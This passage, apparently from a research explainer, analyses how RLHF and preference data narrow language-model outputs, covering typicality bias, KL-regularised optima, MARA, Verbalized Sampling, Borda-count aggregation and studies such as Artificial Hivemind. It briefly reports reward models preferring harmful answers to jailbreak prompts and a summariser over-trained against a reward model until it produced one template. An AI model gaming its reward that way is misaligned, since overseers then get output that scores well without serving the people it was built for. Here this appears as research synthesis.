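Part of α could reflect qualities that the correctness rating doesn't measure, such as clarity, organisation and completeness. A base model also assigns low probability to clumsy grammar and abrupt changes of subject, so a rater who dislikes bad writing will seem to like typical text. Length could be another confounder, because raters often favour long answers, and the later words of a long answer are usually easier to predict from what came before, which raises the average probability per word. A stricter test would match the pairs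 on clarity and length as well, or have people choose between a familiar and an unfamiliar joke that others had found equally funny.

In a broader check, Zhang and colleagues gave five base models pairs of answers from four preference datasets. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in roughly 52 to 62% of pairs. This result has the same weakness, since it could mean that raters like typical text or that good answers are more typical than bad ones. GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets, which showed much the same pattern, so replacing human raters with an LLM judge probably wouldn't remove the cause.

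Reward models may also add their own typicality bias. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated this for the "best" and the "worst" thing. Words that are common in English tended to score higher.

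Positive words also tend to be common, so the researchers adjusted for how positive or negative each word was. Frequent words then scored significantly higher in five of the ten reward models for "greatest", in two for "best" and in eight for "worst". The tendency is therefore real but inconsistent, and unusual words can still score highly. One reward model gave a very high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

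Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models inherit their preference for common words from the base model. A reward model starts out as a language model and may retain some of what it learned about which words are likely. It could therefore favour typical answers even if its raters did not. This can't explain the HelpSteer result, though, because that test used people's ratings directly.

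### How much narrowing would this cause?

The HelpSteer test gives good evidence that α is positive, but the estimate of 0.57 can't go straight into the formula for γ, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the sum over all tokens in the answer.

Applying 0.57 to the log-probability of the whole answer would imply that raters almost never choose the longer of two answers, but they choose it more often than not. Each extra token makes an answer less probable. If the average token has a log-probability of −1 (a probability of 37%), 100 extra tokens would lower the reward by 57 points.

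For answers of equal length, α can be converted by dividing it by the number of tokens. If a joke is 20 tokens long, its average log-probability is one-twentieth of the total, so the α in the formula should be 0.57 / 20, or about 0.03. The table shows how often the trained model would tell the most typical of the three jokes under each reading.

| β | If α = 0.57 applied to the whole joke | If α = 0.57 applies to the average per token |
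|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 55% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 72% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The data support the per-token reading, under which typicality bias barely matters at β = 0.1 and completely dominates at 0.001. The effect at any given β would be even weaker for a story of several hundred tokens. The bias therefore explains a severe collapse only if the developer optimises very strongly, or if something else also narrows the model's outputs.

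### A training target that is already narrow

Strong optimisation can narrow a model without any typicality bias. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ask what a perfectly trained model would look like, with unlimited computing power and good data. Dividing the solution formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z and leaves

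log[π(A) / π(B)] = log[π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

The advantage that A has over B after training is therefore the advantage it started with, plus the difference in reward divided by β.

Suppose the two answers start out equally probable and A scores just 0.1 higher. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, A ends up e^100 times as probable as B, a number with 44 digits. A reward model hardly ever gives two different jokes exactly the same score, so the optimal policy will produce only one of them, even if the difference in score is pure noise.

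The two explanations work together here. Under the per-token estimate, the first joke's typicality gives it a reward about 0.015 higher than the second's. That is a preference of 50.4% to 49.6%, which no rater would notice. But at β = 0.001, training on this reward difference multiplies the ratio of the first joke's probability to the second's by about two million.

When two answers have exactly equal rewards, β drops out of the formula. Such ties are common in maths and programming, where a checker gives every correct answer a 1 and every wrong one a 0. If the reference model produces one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. Training moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones without changing the ratio between the correct ones.

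In most cases, both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a familiar answer with a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one with a reward of 1. The familiar answer was about 6.7 times as probable at the start. Their formula gives the following results:

| β | Rarer, better answer's probability, relative to the familiar one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 times |
| 0.15 | 0.8 times |
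| 0.132 | equal |
| 0.1 | 1.8 times |
| 0.01 | about 10 billion times |

The two answers are equally common at only one value of β. Above that value, the familiar answer is more common. As β falls below it, the better answer soon replaces the familiar one entirely. A developer who wants both can't rely on a single β, because the value that makes two answers equally common differs for each pair of answers on each prompt.

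Many researchers had blamed the direction of the KL penalty. The usual version, KL(π ‖ π_ref), has a reputation for settling on one peak of a distribution, while the reverse order, KL(π_ref ‖ π), has a reputation for covering all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition comes from simple models that can't represent several peaks at once, and that it doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning with a flexible model. With the order reversed, the optimum becomes

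π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers with equal rewards still keep their old ratio, and when β is small, the highest-scoring answers still take nearly all the probability.

Training can remove even more variety than the optimum would. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In repeated runs at several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the model had produced more often before training. Under the formula, the two numbers should have kept their original ratio. Unless the model already chose 1 almost every time, the runs lost variety that the objective would have let them keep. One possible reason is that the number the model produces more often early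 on earns more total reward, so training reinforces it more. A weak KL penalty would do little to restore the balance.

### Rewarding good answers for being unlikely

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a fix that changes only the reward. They call it Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer first sets a threshold τ for what counts as a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, the one that the reference model finds most probable becomes the anchor, z. Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary reward, and every good answer y receives

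new reward = r(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

The less probable a good answer is, the larger its bonus. Suppose each of the three coffee jokes has a reward of 1 and β is 0.1. The most typical joke is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. The second receives 1 + 0.1 × ln(50/30) = 1.05, and the third receives 1 + 0.1 × ln(50/20) = 1.09. These bonuses exactly offset the first joke's higher initial probability, so the optimal policy produces each joke a third of the time.

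In the earlier formula, MARA sets the typicality weight of good answers to −β, so γ is zero. It also replaces these answers' original scores, along with any typicality bias in them. But the original scores still determine which answers pass the threshold, so a reward model that gives unusual jokes lower scores may exclude them before they can receive the bonus.

When the task was to produce a 1 or a 2, many MARA runs ended up producing both numbers almost equally often, and they were correct about as often as ordinary runs. The results for conversation are less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests from real users, using scores from a reward model, and compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms.

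| | Score from a second reward model | Average number of distinct answers | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the scores and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers. Only the version with the reversed penalty clearly produced more distinct answers than ordinary training. Neither version restored the variety of meaning that the model had before training. But MARA improved the scores from a reward model that wasn't used in training, so the extra variety didn't lower quality as that model measured it.

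GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA on models that design drug molecules, where the goal is to find many different candidates. On each of two tasks, MARA produced about 4% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but the molecules' broader structural variety was about the same.

MARA gives the largest bonus to the answers least likely under the reference model, but reward models are unreliable on unusual text, which is partly why the KL penalty exists. If nonsense passes the threshold by mistake, MARA will reward it more than a sensible answer. The method should therefore be safer where a program can check the answers than where a reward model has to score jokes or poems. It also treats brilliant and good answers alike once they pass the threshold, so the developer has to accept some loss of quality among the best answers.

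### Why more randomness doesn't help much

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words, which requires no new training. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

In theory, this could undo typicality bias. If a developer could apply a temperature of γ to whole answers, the result would be

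π_ref(y | x) × exp(r_true(x, y) / (α + β)), rescaled to add up to one

which is the policy that unbiased raters would have produced with a KL coefficient of α + β instead of β. The typicality bias disappears, but so does some of the preference for good answers, because the larger coefficient makes the optimisation weaker.

Real systems apply temperature to one token at a time, which works less well. Banayeeanzade and colleagues examined the next-token probabilities of 14 language models. They typically found a few very probable tokens and a long tail of sensible and senseless continuations. Raising the temperature takes probability away from the most probable tokens, but much of it goes to senseless tokens before the rare, sensible ones become common.

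Developers often try to keep out senseless tokens by allowing only the most probable ones, such as the top 50. This works only if the sensible tokens rank above the senseless ones, and often they don't. A cutoff strict enough to exclude the senseless tokens then also removes some sensible ones. These losses multiply as the text gets longer. If a cutoff keeps half of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, only about one in a thousand of the possible valid texts remains. Larger models ranked the tokens slightly better, but not by enough to solve the problem.

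### Asking for five jokes instead of one

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, also called Verbalized Sampling, changes the prompt. The user asks for several jokes instead of one, with a prompt like "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any request, so a request for one joke gets the best-known joke, while a request for five gets a list of five different ones. The probabilities are meant to reflect how common each joke was in the base model's training text.

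The researchers tested this on about ten models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They generated 30 answers to each prompt with each method and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a separate study, people rated how much the answers in a pair differed, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
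|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, measured diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, measured diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, measured diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, people's ratings | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, people's ratings | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, people's ratings | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized Sampling produced creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as the writing models produced when asked for one answer at a time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored its quality about one point lower out of 100 for poems and jokes, and about three points lower for stories. Larger models gained more diversity and lost less quality than smaller ones.

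Verbalized Sampling also helps show how much diversity a model keeps after training. The base version of Tülu 3 70B, an open model, had a measured diversity of 22.5. After DPO, the model scored 5.3 when researchers asked for one answer at a time, but about 15, or 66.8% of the base model's diversity, with Verbalized Sampling. The trained model could evidently still write the alternatives but seldom did when asked for a single answer.

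That doesn't mean two-thirds of the base model's distribution is intact. When a model writes five jokes in a row, the earlier ones are in its context and it can avoid repeating them, while the base model wrote each of its answers separately. A list could therefore be varied even if the model would give the same joke every time it was asked for just one.

*Verbalized Sampling* tested the probabilities more directly in a small experiment, comparing models' answers to "Name a US state" with how often each state appears as an answer in a large collection of web text. For GPT-4.1, the KL divergence from the web frequencies fell from 0.54 when the prompt asked for one state at a time to 0.44 for a plain list and 0.14 for a list with probabilities. The model seems to retain fairly accurate information about which states people mention most, though naming states is a much simpler task than writing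 stories.

Neither result shows that typicality bias caused the collapse. Asking for a list should help whenever training has narrowed the range of replies to a request for one answer, whether the cause was the raters, the objective or something else. To isolate the raters' effect, researchers would have to train one model on ordinary preference pairs and another on pairs in which typicality no longer predicted the preferred response. Zhang and colleagues did not do this.

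### Do the probabilities add anything?

In the table above, a plain list achieves 59% of the gain in measured diversity for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. Judged by people's ratings, it also achieves most of the gain for jokes, but only about a third for poems and almost none for stories. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found that the probabilities may add nothing. They asked models to list as many valid answers as possible, with or without probabilities, and measured diversity coverage. This is the total quality score of all the distinct answers, as a share of the highest total that the same number of answers could reach, so repeated answers add nothing and poor ones add little.

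On open-ended requests with 50 answers each, GPT-4o covered 11.0% when the prompt asked for a plain list and 8.7% when it also asked for probabilities. For Llama 8B, the figures were 10.0% and 9.2%. Zhang and colleagues' original wording did no better, at 7.3% for GPT-4o and 9.1% for Llama. On simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as naming a country in North America, asking for probabilities helped Llama slightly and hurt GPT-4o.

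The two studies aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues measured differences in meaning separately from quality, asked for five answers at a time, and found the largest gains in models stronger than the two Liu and colleagues tested. Still, asking for a plain list is a sensible first step. Asking for probabilities as well may help with poems and stories, where people noticed a difference, but Liu and colleagues found no consistent benefit.

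Asking for many answers in one list produces more variety but lowers quality. Liu and colleagues took a set of real users' requests and collected 50 answers to each from 18 open models. On average, a model gave 13.7 distinct answers when asked for one at a time, 18.3 when asked for two at a time and 27.8 when asked for all 50 in one list. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 4.5 and then 3.7 out of 10, and answers near the end of a list were worse than those near the start. On a second set of requests, answers in a list were about a third as long as those given one at a time.

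The drop in quality may be partly an artefact of the scoring. The scores came from a reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, and reward models often give longer answers higher scores. This model is also one of the ten that Christian and colleagues tested for a preference for common words. An unusual, short answer might score lower than a person would rate it. Short answers are fine for cat names, but a user who asks for ten stories at once may get ten outlines.

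## What does a model learn when its raters disagree?

Many raters share typicality bias, so it pushes a model in the same direction whoever does the rating. Raters often want opposite things on style, humour or politics, but the reward model still has to give each answer a single score.

Suppose raters compare three reviews of the same restaurant, one blunt, one neutral and one florid, and rank them like this:

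| Share of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Blunt | Neutral | Florid |
| 40% | Florid | Neutral | Blunt |
| 10% | Neutral | Blunt | Florid |
| 10% | Neutral | Florid | Blunt |

Neutral beats blunt 60 to 40, because raters who like florid or neutral best all prefer neutral to blunt. It beats florid by the same margin, because raters who like blunt or neutral best all prefer neutral to florid. Blunt and florid tie. So neutral wins both of its comparisons, although only a fifth of raters like it best.

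As in the first section, a 60–40 preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.405, so the neutral review scores 0.405 higher than each of the other two. If the reference model writes all three equally often, the trained policy writes the neutral review 1.5 / (1.5 + 1 + 1) = 43% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the 1.5 becomes 57.7 and the policy writes the neutral review 97% of the time, even though four raters in five would have preferred something else.

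### An election among answers

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's taste for florid prose, income, mood or reading of the instructions. They proved that a reward model trained on such choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating another candidate answer. The neutral answer has a Borda count of 60%. The blunt and florid answers each have 45%, the average of 40% against the neutral answer and 50% against each other.

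Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when, for every answer y,

average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average share of comparisons that y actually wins

If the left side were too small, raising r(y) would reduce the loss, and if it were too large, lowering r(y) would. The left side grows with r(y), so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

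The Borda count rewards answers that many people find acceptable and penalises those that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that this favours bland options over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that every preference-learning loss works as a voting rule, whether or not the developer thinks of it as one. Training can therefore favour bland answers even if nobody intended it to.

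Siththaranjan and colleagues also found a compromise of this kind in real data. In a dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the training data didn't show the reward model which standard applied. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. One trained only on the harmlessness labels did so for 3.7%, and one trained on both did so for 25.1%.

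### When the compromise loses

The neutral review wins because of the raters who like it best. The table below varies the size of each group but keeps neutral as the second choice of everyone who prefers blunt or florid. It assumes that raters compare every pair equally often.

| Blunt first | Florid first | Neutral first | Highest score | Neutral's share at β = 1 | Neutral's share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
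| 40% | 40% | 20% | Neutral | 43% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | Three-way tie | 33% | 33% |
| 52% | 28% | 20% | Neutral | 42% | 70% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | Blunt | 40% | 19% |

If nobody likes neutral best and the other two camps are equal, every comparison splits 50–50 and the compromise has no advantage. If one camp is a clear majority, its favourite wins, but a bare majority isn't enough. Suppose a fifth of raters like neutral best and 52% like blunt best. Blunt beats neutral 52 to 48, but neutral still gets the higher score because it does much better against florid than blunt does. Blunt would need more than 55% of raters to score highest.

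The result changes if the developer first replaces the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice, a step Halpern and colleagues say is common. The score then depends on how many rivals an answer beats, by any margin, so the blunt answer wins with 52%. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF also follows pairwise majorities when a single person labels each comparison, as InstructGPT's contractors usually did. With only one label, though, the "majority" on each pair is that one person's choice.

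An answer's score also depends on what the raters compared it with. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people rank blue first, red second and green third, and the other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Across all the pairwise comparisons, red gets seven votes, blue six and green two, so red has the highest Borda count. Without green, blue beats red three to two.

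Near-copies can have the same effect. In the last row of the table, blunt wins 65% of its comparisons on average and neutral wins 60%. If the candidates include three almost identical florid reviews instead of one, neutral wins 70% and blunt 67.5%, because neutral beats florid by more than blunt does. Neutral now has the higher score, although the raters' preferences haven't changed. Halpern and colleagues expect this to be a common problem for language models, which often produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

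Some disagreements don't fit on a single scale. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the dataset covers all three pairs equally, the reward model gives the answers equal scores. If it lacks comparisons between A and C, the reward model predicts that 80% of people would prefer A to C, when only a third do. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a cycle like this to show that RLHF's result depends on which pairs the developer collected.

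### From a majority to near-certainty

The Borda count determines which answer scores highest, but how often the model gives that answer depends on optimisation. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a trained model may almost never give the answers a minority prefers, even when its reward model represents everyone's choices perfectly. They call this "preference collapse".

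Xiao and colleagues blame the KL penalty, which makes the result depend on the reference model's habits as well as the raters' choices. In the first section's two-answer example, the only setting in the table where the trained model matched the raters' 60–40 split was the one where β was 1 and the reference model gave both answers equally often. Xiao and colleagues found that replacing the KL penalty with other measures from the same mathematical family doesn't remove the bias. Stopping training early doesn't remove it either, because the training objective itself is skewed.

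Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, if the reference model gives two answers equal probability, the one that 80% of people prefer ends up with 99.9999% of the probability.

Collapsing to the majority answer is sometimes good. If 80% of raters pick the right answer to a sum and 20% make a mistake, the model shouldn't be wrong one time in five. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on about 37% of comparisons in the Anthropic dataset, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. Their training method can in theory reproduce the raters' proportions exactly, but it worked best at a setting between exact reproduction and ordinary training. Whether collapse is a fault therefore depends on why the raters disagreed, which the labels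 don't record.

### Mild preferences and strong ones

Pairwise choices also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another, as the birthday toasts in the first section showed. Suppose the people who like blunt or florid reviews give their favourite a 7 out of 7, neutral a 6 and the opposite style a 1. The people in the middle give neutral a 5 and the others a 4. Neutral then averages 5.8, and blunt and florid average 4.0 each, so the compromise is also the best answer on average. Now suppose the fans of blunt and florid reviews give neutral a 3 and the opposite style a 2, while all other ratings stay the same. Everyone still ranks the reviews in the same order, but neutral now averages 3.4 and the others 4.4, so either distinctive style would please people more on average.

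The rankings are the same in both cases, so the raters make the same choices and the reward model learns the same scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always work out which answer has the highest average value to people. Halpern and colleagues give an especially simple example. A population that is indifferent between two answers produces the same 50–50 split as one divided between strong, opposed preferences.

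Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. The information slightly annoys the majority but could determine whether a poorer student can afford college. A reward model trained on the users' choices would reflect only that most of them preferred the answer without this information.

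Giving less weight to strong feelings can also be sensible, since it stops a small group with extreme views from dominating the results. When disagreement affects every answer in the same way, like random noise, the Borda count generally ranks answers by their average value.

The compromise itself can lose out when this information is missing. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) describes three ways of answering three questions. The first wins on two questions and comes last on the third. A compromise comes second on all three, nearly matching the first on the two questions it wins and doing much better on the third. The compromise has the highest total value, but the Borda count chooses the first approach because it gives each narrow win the same weight as the large loss.

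To measure how strongly people prefer one answer over another, Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, had five people say how much they would pay to replace the worse answer in a pair with the better one. No real money changed hands. They collected more than 25,000 judgments, and stating an amount took roughly 6 to 10% longer than only choosing an answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. Some advantage was expected, since the first model had learned from the same kind of number it was predicting, but the gap should have been small if the choices had already captured how strongly people felt.

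### Seventy models, similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is the largest study of how models handle requests with many good answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real conversations with GPT-4. About 58% were requests for creative writing and 15% for brainstorming, though a query could belong to several categories. The researchers gave 100 of these queries to more than 70 language models and reported detailed results for 25, with 50 answers per model to each query.

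The researchers measured similarity by converting each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists, with 1 as the highest possible similarity. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8, while randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o described an iPhone case with several of the same phrases, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word for a page about success and wealth.

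Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found a smaller effect. Answers to different queries share no topic, so almost any two sensible answers to the same query look similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same query that expressed different ideas. They sorted the ideas in two ways, by having a language model label them and by grouping the numerical lists.

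| Pairs of answers to the same query | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs in *Artificial Hivemind*, with a sampling method meant to add variety | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, sorted by numerical grouping | 61% | 32% |

Much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question in the same format. But ordinary pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the answers do repeat ideas.

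Schaeffer and colleagues also challenged the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues originally reported that the answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 2,150 of the original answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90% and weaving in 3%, so the answers were, if anything, more concentrated on one idea than first described. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* refers only to two visible regions of a plot.

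Nobody has yet shown that people would do better. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece. Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from online workers but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgments, from 25 people per item. Of these, 18,750 were ratings of single answers from 1 to 5, and 12,500 were choices between two answers. Most preference datasets have only a few labels per item, too few to tell whether the population is split or one rater was careless. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and sometimes their choices were spread almost evenly over the options.

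The researchers then compared the average human judgments with scores from 56 language models, six leading reward models and four LLM judges. The scores matched human judgments less well when people disagreed or considered the answers about equally good. Some of this drop is unavoidable. If people rate every answer in a group at about 4, the ratings differ little, and much of that difference is chance, so a reward model has little to predict. But it will still give those answers slightly different scores, and strong optimisation will exaggerate the differences.

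*Artificial Hivemind* leaves open whether the models are alike because of their training text, preference training or learning from each other's output, so it doesn't show that ratings were the cause.

### Raters can choose only from what they see

Similar answers also limit what raters can teach a model. One grieving person might want a reply that draws on their faith, while another might want a secular one. If the model offers each of them four secular replies, both have to choose one, and the dataset doesn't record that they wanted different things.

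Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how often this happens. They surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among a default answer from Llama 3.3 70B and three prepared answers. Most sets of prepared answers varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

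In every country, people's choices centred on the balanced answers but spread widely in all directions. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model scores on both dimensions.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much more varied people are than models. Each person saw only about seven prompts for each dimension, so someone who chose at random could easily end up far from the centre, while the researchers averaged each model's scores over all the prompts. But random choices can't explain why the models all lean the same way.

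The researchers drew sets of four answers from one model, as a developer might for raters to compare. Only 15% of these sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included a security-minded one. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help. Even the answers in PRISM, an existing dataset built from 21 models and a diverse group of raters, varied too little for standard training methods to learn preferences along these dimensions.

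Changing the prompt helped here, just as asking for five jokes at once did. The researchers asked one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", which raised the two rates to 60% and 53%. Models trained on these sets learned preferences along both dimensions much better than models trained on answers drawn from 21 models. The researchers then used this method to build *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so other researchers can see where people disagree.

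### Are the labels preferences at all?

Better candidates help only if raters have preferences to express. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels don't reflect a settled preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion about, and that wording can change their answers.

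Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of scores that the same rater gave to very similar material. In PRISM, 20% of these pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, 36% did. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another.

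The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given the same answer very different scores. In 25 of them, they judged that the person had no real preference, usually because the content was too trivial to have a view on. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a judgment on the spot and a different one later. For example, someone might see a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model as fair one day and evasive the next. These figures cover only the inconsistent cases, and the researchers had to infer the reasons from the content.

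In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, so the inconsistency did not average out. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

This doesn't mean the filtered labels are more accurate. A strict rater who gives almost everything 100 will look very consistent, so the filter may select for strictness as much as careful thought. Close votes can also flip whenever anyone leaves the panel. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering would produce better reward models. They also accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

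These results make it harder to decide what to do about a divided vote. If 40% of raters consistently prefer florid reviews, a model that never writes one serves them poorly, but if those raters would choose differently tomorrow, training a model to preserve their 40% share would preserve noise. A developer could tell the difference by asking some raters the same question twice, but most preference datasets contain no repeated questions.

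### The average person's taste

People often want different kinds of things from a model, rather than the same things in different amounts, so RLHF can't simply give it the taste of the average person. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries described the AI they would like. Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49% mentioned it, and most other values were each mentioned by fewer than a quarter. Even the people who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, such as cited sources, expert opinion or a willingness to state unpopular views. Some wanted a model to behave like a human, and others specifically didn't.

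The answers were only about 40 words long, so people who didn't mention truthfulness may still care about it. But the conflicting requests are harder to dismiss. A model that behaves somewhat like a human might satisfy neither the people who want humanlike behavior nor the people who don't.

The five-country survey also counts against the claim. People's choices in the survey centred on balanced answers, while the models leaned towards secular and self-expressive ones. If training had given the models the average person's values, the models should have been closer to the middle. The models' raters may not have resembled the general public, and other parts of training could also have shifted the models' values.

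The theory supports only the claim that RLHF favours the answer that wins most often among the raters used, against the alternatives they saw. Recruiting more representative raters would change whose choices count, but not how training combines them. If the whole population split 40–40–20 over restaurant reviews, a perfectly trained model at β = 0.1 would still write the neutral review 97% of the time.

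## How much of this comes from ratings, and how much from the rest of training?

Ratings can make a model's answers more alike and more agreeable, but developers also train chat models on example answers, other models' output and tasks that a program can check. People often blame RLHF for a behavior without checking which stage of training produced it. An influential early example was *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous researcher janus about OpenAI's instruction-following model text-davinci-002.

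When janus repeatedly asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?", the model kept replying that there is no one answer to the question, often giving its next word a probability above 99%. The base model, davinci, gave varied replies. When prompted for a random whole number between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while davinci's choices were spread fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. janus also rewrote part of text-davinci-002's answer about bugs to say that some people naively mistake shadows for substance. The model continued sensibly from the new sentence, then ended with exactly the same line as before, that individuals must decide for themselves whether bugs are real.

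In the post's original title, janus blamed RLHF. Like many other people, janus had assumed that OpenAI used RLHF on text-davinci-002. Several credible sources later told janus that it had not, and janus added a correction at the top of the post.

The correction doesn't rule out human ratings as a cause. OpenAI had written that the InstructGPT models it offered to customers learned from "the same human feedback data" through a "similar but slightly different training method". Ratings can shape a model without reinforcement learning, for instance if it is trained to imitate only the answers raters liked best. The post also discusses a summarisation model that OpenAI deliberately over-trained against a reward model. That model wrote its summaries in a single template, which included the misspelling "postponees". RLHF can therefore cause mode collapse, though models can also collapse without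 it.

### An early comparison of the stages

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of LLaMA 7B that summarised Reddit posts. The SFT version learned from about 120,000 posts with summaries. The RLHF version was the SFT version trained further with PPO, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons.

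Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning. Its summaries of different posts were only slightly more alike. A third measure, based on whether sentences implied or contradicted each other, showed no meaningful difference.

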